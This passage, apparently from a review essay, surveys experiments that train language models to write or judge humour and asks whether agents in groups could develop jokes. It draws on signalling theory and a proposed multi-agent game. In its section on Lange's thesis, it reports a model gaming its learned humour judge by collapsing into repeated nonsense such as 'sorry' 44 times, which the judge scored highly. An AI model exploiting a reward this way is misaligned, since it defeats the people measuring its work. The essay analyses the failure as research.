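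*HumorGen* found no benefit from DPO when the model had already learned from a large set of selected jokes. Two larger models wrote 24 jokes for each of 1,200 prompts while playing six comic characters, such as a cynic and an absurdist. Llama 3.3 70B ranked the jokes, and a 7-billion-parameter model learned to imitate the top ten for each prompt. Ajayi and Mitra then tried to improve this model with either DPO or an offline version of GRPO that used the existing jokes and rankings.

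On 400 new prompts, again judged by Llama, the model trained only by imitation scored 1,128 points, the DPO version 1,124 and the offline GRPO version 1,071. The difference between the first two could easily be due to chance. The 57-point gap between imitation and offline GRPO means that imitation would be expected to win about 58 per cent of comparisons. Ajayi and Mitra attribute the weaker result to a few highly rated jokes that raised each group's average, so that most jokes fell below it and training consisted mainly of discouraging weak jokes.

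Unlike in ordinary GRPO, the model in the offline method never gets a score for a joke it has just written, so the method's failure is weak evidence about whether training with live feedback would work. Another weakness is that Llama both selected the training jokes and judged the results, although a second model judge ranked the systems in a similar order.

Three people also judged 60 pairs of jokes, and Llama matched their consensus on 58.3 per cent. If chance is 50 per cent, this could be luck, because the margin of error with 60 pairs is about 12 points, though Ajayi and Mitra call the result well above chance. The pairs covered 12 kinds of comparison, and five pairs for each is far too few to show whether people preferred one training method to another.

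### When a judge prefers nonsense

Lange (2026), in *Generating humor with information-theoretic reward signals*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, gives the most detailed account of how a learned humour reward can fail. Lange first trained a judge on people's ratings of *New Yorker* captions. A small Qwen3 model learned to imitate well-rated captions, and GRPO then tried to raise a reward that combined the judge's score with

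λ_v log p(x | y) − λ_o log p(y | x),

where x is the cartoon's description and y is the caption. The first term is high when a model could work out the cartoon from the caption, and the second makes the reward higher when the caption is hard to predict from the cartoon. Together they are meant to favour captions that are relevant but surprising.

At the slowest training speed that Lange tested, more than 70 per cent of the captions were identical to those the model had written before GRPO. At higher speeds the reward rose, but the model ended up writing the same text for all 44 test cartoons. One such caption repeated the word "sorry" 44 times, and another repeated "myth". The judge scored this nonsense higher than ordinary captions. Adding the reward for relevance and surprise made the model collapse more easily, at a tenth of the training speed that caused collapse with the judge alone.

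The training algorithm seems to have worked. When Lange rewarded captions for exceeding a minimum length instead of for humour, the model soon learned to get more reward. The problem was the judge, which had been trained only on real captions and had no basis for scoring anything else.

Lange tried to fix the judge by adding empty captions, repeated words and other rubbish to its training data, all with a humour score of zero. The judge learned to recognise these examples almost perfectly, but still rated the repeated "sorry" above natural captions. Its accuracy on captions written by people fell from 81 to 62 per cent, because adding examples at the bottom of the scale pushed the scores of good captions closer together. As with Larson's check for plausible English, the fix made the judge worse at recognising good material.

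Lange also trained a judge on headlines in which somebody had changed one word to make them funny. The judge often rewarded a surprising word that added nothing. In one headline about Puerto Rican migration, an editor changed "Florida politics" to "tree politics". People rated this 0.4 out of 3, and the judge predicted 2.94. In another, Donald Trump presses a button on his desk and a butler brings him a comb instead of a Coke. People rated it 2.6, presumably because of jokes about Trump's hair, and the judge predicted 0.23. The judge seems to have responded to how odd the word was rather than to whether it made sense.

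Forty-six people then ranked three captions for each of 20 cartoons. The human caption came first in 66.4 per cent of the 920 rankings, the caption from the model trained only to imitate in 18.9 per cent, and the GRPO model's caption in 14.7 per cent. People preferred the human caption to the GRPO caption 78.9 per cent of the time. The judge had picked the GRPO model's captions over human ones in about 60 per cent of comparisons, but the survey set a higher standard by using only well-rated human captions.

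The survey is good evidence that people preferred the human captions, but it is weaker evidence about GRPO. The version surveyed came from the slow training that had left most captions unchanged, so raters had little chance of finding it better or worse than the model it started from.

### Choosing a caption instead of writing one

GRPO worked better when the model only had to recognise a good caption. In *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL models, which can process images, on two tasks. One was to choose a cartoon's caption from five options, and the other was to pick which of two captions the public had preferred. The model also had to explain its reasoning.

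The models first read material about cartoon humour and imitated detailed explanations of cartoons. GRPO then used the reward

R = λ_a R_a + λ_f R_f + 1[R_a = 1](λ_p R_p + λ_s R_s).

R_a is 1 for a correct answer, and R_f rewards the right format. R_p and R_s come from a model judge, which checks whether the reasoning refers to important details in the cartoon and follows guidelines on comic style. Because of the bracketed condition, R_p and R_s count only when the answer is correct.

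The largest model's accuracy at picking the preferred caption rose from 55.6 to 76.1 per cent over the whole programme. People without special expertise averaged 65.6 per cent. Tests on the smallest model show what the different rewards contributed:

| Stage of training | Matching | Picking the preferred caption |
|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 49.0% | 56.9% |
| GRPO with answer and format rewards | 60.7% | 58.0% |
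| GRPO with all four rewards | 59.7% | 64.4% |

Rewarding correct answers was enough to improve matching. The model judge helped only with choosing between captions, which requires more than knowing what a cartoon shows.

The improvement was smaller on harder comparisons. When the choice was between a top-ten caption and one ranked about 1,000, the largest model's accuracy rose from 53.7 to 62.6 per cent. Zhou and colleagues' version of GPT-4o had reached 84.7 per cent on this kind of comparison after training directly on votes. With captions ranked about 30 and 300, the largest model scored 50.9 per cent, which is no better than guessing.

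These tasks are easier to reward than joke writing because each has a recorded answer. A model that must choose caption A or B can't raise its score by writing "sorry" 44 times. When a model writes its own caption, however, it can produce text that no voter has rated, so somebody or something has to judge it. Vural and colleagues report that their models can also write plausible captions without being trained to, but they did not ask people to rate those captions.

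### Did the second agent matter?

In most of these experiments the other model was only a judge, and some training stages used no live judge at all.

| Experiment | Conversation partner | Source of the reward or preferences | Human ratings of the trained model's humour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes for GPT-4.1 | None | GPT-4.1 | Informal opinions only |
| Larson | A language model | Predicted laughter and automatic checks | One developer's review |
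| Zhang and colleagues | None | Readers' votes | None |
| *HumorGen* | None | Llama 3.3 70B | 3 people, 60 pairs |
| Lange | None | A judge trained on people's ratings, plus relevance and surprise | 46 people, 920 rankings |
| Vural and colleagues | None | Recorded answers and a model judge | None |

Only Larson's model practised with a partner that could respond to it. It is unclear how much the partner contributed, because the reward came from a separate audience and Larson reports no control model that practised on fixed transcripts. The partner may have done no more than supply opening lines.

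## Would agents joke if nobody rewarded jokes?

Larson's reward depended directly on predicted laughter. Without such a reward, reinforcement learning would strengthen joking only if jokes helped an agent earn some other reward. Researchers have proposed several ways humour might benefit people, and each suggests what a training environment would need to contain.

### Laughing together

Monkeys and apes maintain their relationships by grooming each other, which releases endorphins, the brain's own opiates. But grooming takes time, and an animal usually grooms only one partner at a time. In *Laughter and its role in the evolution of human social bonding* (2022), the psychologist Robin Dunbar finds that no primate species spends more than 18.5 per cent of the day on it. He calculates that people, whose groups average about 154 members, would need to spend 41 per cent of the day grooming. He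 proposes that laughter helped to make up the difference because several people can laugh at once. In everyday conversation, an average of 2.7 people laugh together.

Endorphins in the brain are hard to measure, so experimenters usually test how long people can bear pain, for example from an inflated blood-pressure cuff. The Royal Society's *Laughter is the best medicine* (2011) reported early results in which 15 minutes of comedy in company raised people's pain threshold by about 10 per cent. Dunbar's review covers seven experiments with 268 people in total, in which thresholds rose after comedy but not after a documentary or a drama. Brain scans of 12 men showed a correlation of 0.79 between how often they laughed and endorphin activity in part of the frontal lobes.

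The evidence that laughter brings people closer is weaker. In *Laughter influences social bonding but not prosocial generosity to friends and strangers*, Dunbar, Frangou and colleagues (2021) showed 52 people either a comedy or a wildlife documentary in small groups of strangers. People who laughed more reported a larger increase in closeness to their group, with a correlation of 0.62 among women but none among men. The comedy did not raise closeness significantly when men and women were analysed together. Laughter had no reliable effect on how much money people said they would give to a stranger.

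If Dunbar is right, agents would joke without being rewarded for it only if they met the same partners repeatedly, had more partners than they could look after one at a time, and gained something from keeping them. Agents have no endorphins, so a shared signal would be useful to them only if it predicted how a partner would behave later.

### Jokes as tests of shared knowledge

Suppose a manager's chair collapses in a meeting. The next day, somebody offers a colleague a seat and she says, "I'd rather stand." Anyone who was at the meeting may laugh, while a newcomer hears an ordinary refusal. *Signals of humor* (Bryant and Flamson, 2013) summarises Flamson and Barrett's encryption theory, in which deliberate humour is an honest signal that speaker and audience share information. The colleague could hardly have made the joke without knowing about the chair, and those who laugh show that they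 know too.

She could have said openly that she was at the meeting. *The Evolution of Covert Signaling* (Smaldino, Flamson and McElreath, 2018) models when a hint is better than a plain statement. In the model, a proportion s of pairs are similar, for instance in their values. An open signal reaches a proportion R of the population and shows each receiver whether the signaller is similar or different. A covert signal reaches a smaller proportion, r, of the similar agents, and nobody else notices it. Agents like those they know to be similar and dislike those they know to be different.

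Pairs of agents then work together. When they can choose partners, agents in a similar pair earn 1 point each and those in a dissimilar pair earn nothing. When they must work with whoever is available, each earns 1 point. An agent loses d from that point if its partner dislikes it, and there is a small further penalty if the dislike is mutual.

This example uses s = 0.1, d = 0.1, R = 0.5 and r = 0.125, and assumes that everyone else signals openly and is neutral towards strangers. An open signal makes 0.5 × 0.9 = 45 per cent of the population dislike the sender, which loses an average of 0.045 points when partners are assigned. A covert signal avoids this loss. When agents choose their partners, an open signal has an advantage, but it may be small. If liking or disliking changes the odds of a pairing by only 10 per cent, the sender finds a similar partner 12.0 per cent of the time with an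 open signal and 11.1 per cent with a covert one. The open signal therefore gains about 0.009 points when agents choose their partners and loses 0.045 when partners are assigned, so a covert signal is better if the two situations are equally common.

The advantage disappears if agents are good at avoiding partners they dislike. Agents then benefit from disliking anyone who has not proved similar, so a hint that goes unnoticed no longer protects the sender. A training environment would therefore need knowledge that only some agents share, and agents that cannot always choose their partners.

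Smaldino and colleagues show that hinting can be beneficial, but their model doesn't show that humour evolved as a way to hint. The model also covers political "dog whistles", which have a special meaning for some listeners and need not be funny.

### Catching mistakes and correcting neighbours

In *Inside Jokes*, Matthew Hurley, Daniel Dennett and Reginald Adams describe mirth as a reward for discovering that one has taken something false for granted. A mind has to guess quickly from incomplete information, and an unnoticed wrong guess can lead to further errors. Checking takes effort, so a mind that enjoyed catching its own mistakes would check more often. On this account, comedians exploit that pleasure by planting a false assumption and then exposing it. This would explain why a joke is less funny when repeated, since the listener no longer makes the mistake. The theory rests mainly on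 an argument about what a mind would need, and it needs direct experimental tests.

A designer could reproduce this benefit by making agents lose points for acting on false beliefs and letting them check those beliefs first. That alone would make agents careful, but it wouldn't teach them to joke. A listener gains when a speaker exposes the listener's mistake, but the speaker gains only if the listener returns the favour, perhaps by choosing the speaker as a partner.

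Teasing may have a different use, as a mild way to enforce norms. Bicchieri's list of sanctions includes ridicule, and people can tease an offender to show they have noticed, without starting a fight. *Laughter and effective presidential leadership* cites research in which laughter signals playfulness and harmless intent in dogs, rats and primates. This supports the idea only indirectly, because a signal of play need not enforce a norm.

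Teasing could make it worthwhile for an individual agent to enforce a norm. In the earlier example of a group of ten, preventing a violation saved each member 0.5 points, but the punisher lost 2 points by punishing the offender. Suppose a teaser loses only 0.1 points and the tease prevents a violation 40 per cent of the time. The teaser then gains an average of 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.1 points, whereas the punisher had a net loss of 1.5. The offender must still have a reason to respond to the tease, such as the risk of real punishment next time. A plain warning might work just as well, so agents would have a reason to tease instead only if open accusations provoked retaliation.

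### A game that might produce jokes

These conditions could all be part of one game. Forty agents start with random weights, play many rounds and can recognise each other. In each round, small groups witness different events in separate rooms, so that any two agents have a 10 per cent chance of having seen the same one. Everyone then meets. Agents take turns to send a string of symbols to the whole company, and any listener can answer with a single symbol. Finally, they work in pairs under these rules:

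- In half the rounds, agents try to choose their partners. A pair earns 1 point each if both saw the same event, and nothing otherwise.
- In the other half, the game assigns partners. Each agent earns 1 point, minus 0.5 if its partner knows that they saw different events. This deduction stands in for dislike.
- An agent that acts on a false belief about its surroundings loses 1 point.
- An agent can fine a partner that shirks, which costs it 2 points, or send a warning for 0.1.

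The reward does not depend on what the messages or answers say. Suppose an agent that openly announces what it saw finds a suitable partner 60 per cent of the time, one that hints does so 30 per cent of the time, and one that stays silent does so 10 per cent of the time. With an assigned partner, the open agent loses an average of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 points. Before any fines or mistakes, the averages per round are

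open: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.575,

hint: 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65,

silent: 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55.

Hinting earns the most reward, but the easiest hint to learn is probably a password shared between allies. Agents that saw the chair collapse might all say "mip", which means nothing to agents that didn't see it.

An experimenter could look for three differences between a joke and a code. First, a joke should lead listeners to expect one thing and then make sense in another way, which the experimenter could check by having the networks predict each symbol before it arrives. Second, a joke should work the first time. An agent that sees the collapsing chair but has never met the group's signals for that event should be able to work out a new joke about it, but it would have to learn a code. Third, listeners should respond less to a joke when they hear it again, while a code keeps working.

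A riddle could pass all these tests. The evidence for humour would be stronger if the messages also played on the group's rules, for example by pretending to accuse an innocent agent, and if listeners answered them without fining anyone.

### What groups of agents have produced

A brief search found no report of a trained population that had developed humour from scratch. The search focused on groups of language models, so it could have missed work on smaller networks. The trained populations described earlier had little opportunity to joke. Toquebiau and colleagues' agents, for example, sent one symbol at a time, which is too short for a set-up and a punchline, and their training rewarded clarity.

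Jones and Hauert (2026), in *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, gave language models more freedom. They gave groups of three models a shared text store and told each model to "Explore and play!" The weights stayed fixed, and the models kept only what they had stored or sent to each other from one cycle to the next. Old text gradually became corrupted and disappeared after about 16 cycles unless the models rewrote it.

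In ten runs of 100 cycles, the agents divided up roles, invented worlds and myths, and wrote between 75,000 and 149,000 words per run. Their inventions included a "Void Garden" and a "Ghost-Orchard", and some names stayed in use for almost an entire run. Such names could provide the shared knowledge an in-joke needs. Jones and Hauert report no jokes, but they deliberately say little about the texts' content. They made the texts public, so somebody could look for jokes in them.

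Other simulations have produced shared references. *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities* (2024) reports that agents' "hallucinations", such as a cave that one of them mentioned, became common knowledge within clusters. In *Project Sid* (2024), 500 agents in Minecraft spread "memes", but the paper uses the word for any idea that passes between agents. The designers also introduced a parody religion, Pastafarianism, by creating 20 priests.

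A developer's undated blog post, *emergent culture memes*, makes the most direct claim, that agents created running jokes although nobody had told them to. However, the system showed the agents which phrases were spreading and how many agents had used each one, which is a strong hint to repeat those phrases.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, is a larger but less controlled example. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) lists humour among the subjects of the communities it sampled, but this doesn't show how often agents joked or whether the jokes were new. The site also has upvotes and a reputation score, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), so joking there can earn approval.

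It is also hard to know whether a human prompted a post. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) traces most of the site's dramatic content, including its new religions, to agents that showed strong signs of human prompting. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), which covers the site's first three and a half days, finds that conversations were shallow and that agents seldom replied to each other. A site like this offers few of the lasting partnerships that Dunbar's account requires.

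### Copying or inventing?

If a language model told a good joke unprompted, it could be imitating the countless human jokes in its training data, which is a simpler explanation than social need. In *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!* (2023), which Larson cites, Jentzsch and Kersting studied the jokes ChatGPT repeated and suspected that it had not invented them. A joke about an event inside a simulation would have new content, but the model could still have copied its form.

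*Do AI Agents Gossip?* (2026) raises a similar question about gossip. Agents might reinvent it because it solves problems of group life, or they might never take it up because it is only a human habit. The paper compares Moltbook with a Taiwanese forum for people. If agents on Moltbook do gossip, though, they may be continuing a habit from their training text.

The surest control would be to train agents without any human text, as in the game above. For language models, the equivalent would be pre-training on text without jokes, irony or discussion of humour, but it would be very hard to filter all of these out.

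An easier experiment could test whether social benefits affect joking. Two copies of a language model would train in versions of a game that were identical except that, in one, agents would lose nothing when an assigned partner knew they were different. If joking were only a habit from pre-training, both copies should joke about equally often afterwards. If joking became more common only in the version where hinting helped agents, the benefit would be affecting how often they joked, though they could still have copied the idea of a joke from people.

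### Does humour need feelings or a body?

One objection is that none of this could be humour, because humour involves amusement and agents may feel nothing. Dunbar's research gives the objection some support. He thinks laughter probably releases endorphins because it empties the lungs and strains the diaphragm, and a neural network has no lungs or diaphragm. If mirth is a pleasure, as Hurley, Dennett and Adams hold, a system without feelings would also lack that reward.

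A joke's social function may not depend on how it feels. The agents in Smaldino and colleagues' model have only signals, attitudes and payoffs, and "dislike" is just a label that affects how pairs form and what they earn. Covert signals spread anyway when they bring higher payoffs. Smaldino and colleagues leave open whether agents inherit strategies or learn them, so the same reasoning could apply to agents in training. Dunbar also separates jokes from laughter. He thinks laughter is much older than language and that jokes are one way to trigger it.

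The reply is convincing about the function of humour but leaves out part of what humour is to people. People joke with strangers they will never meet again and laugh at books when alone, presumably because they enjoy it. An agent that had learned to joke only to find partners would have no reason to continue once its partners were secure, unless its designer also gave it something like enjoyment.
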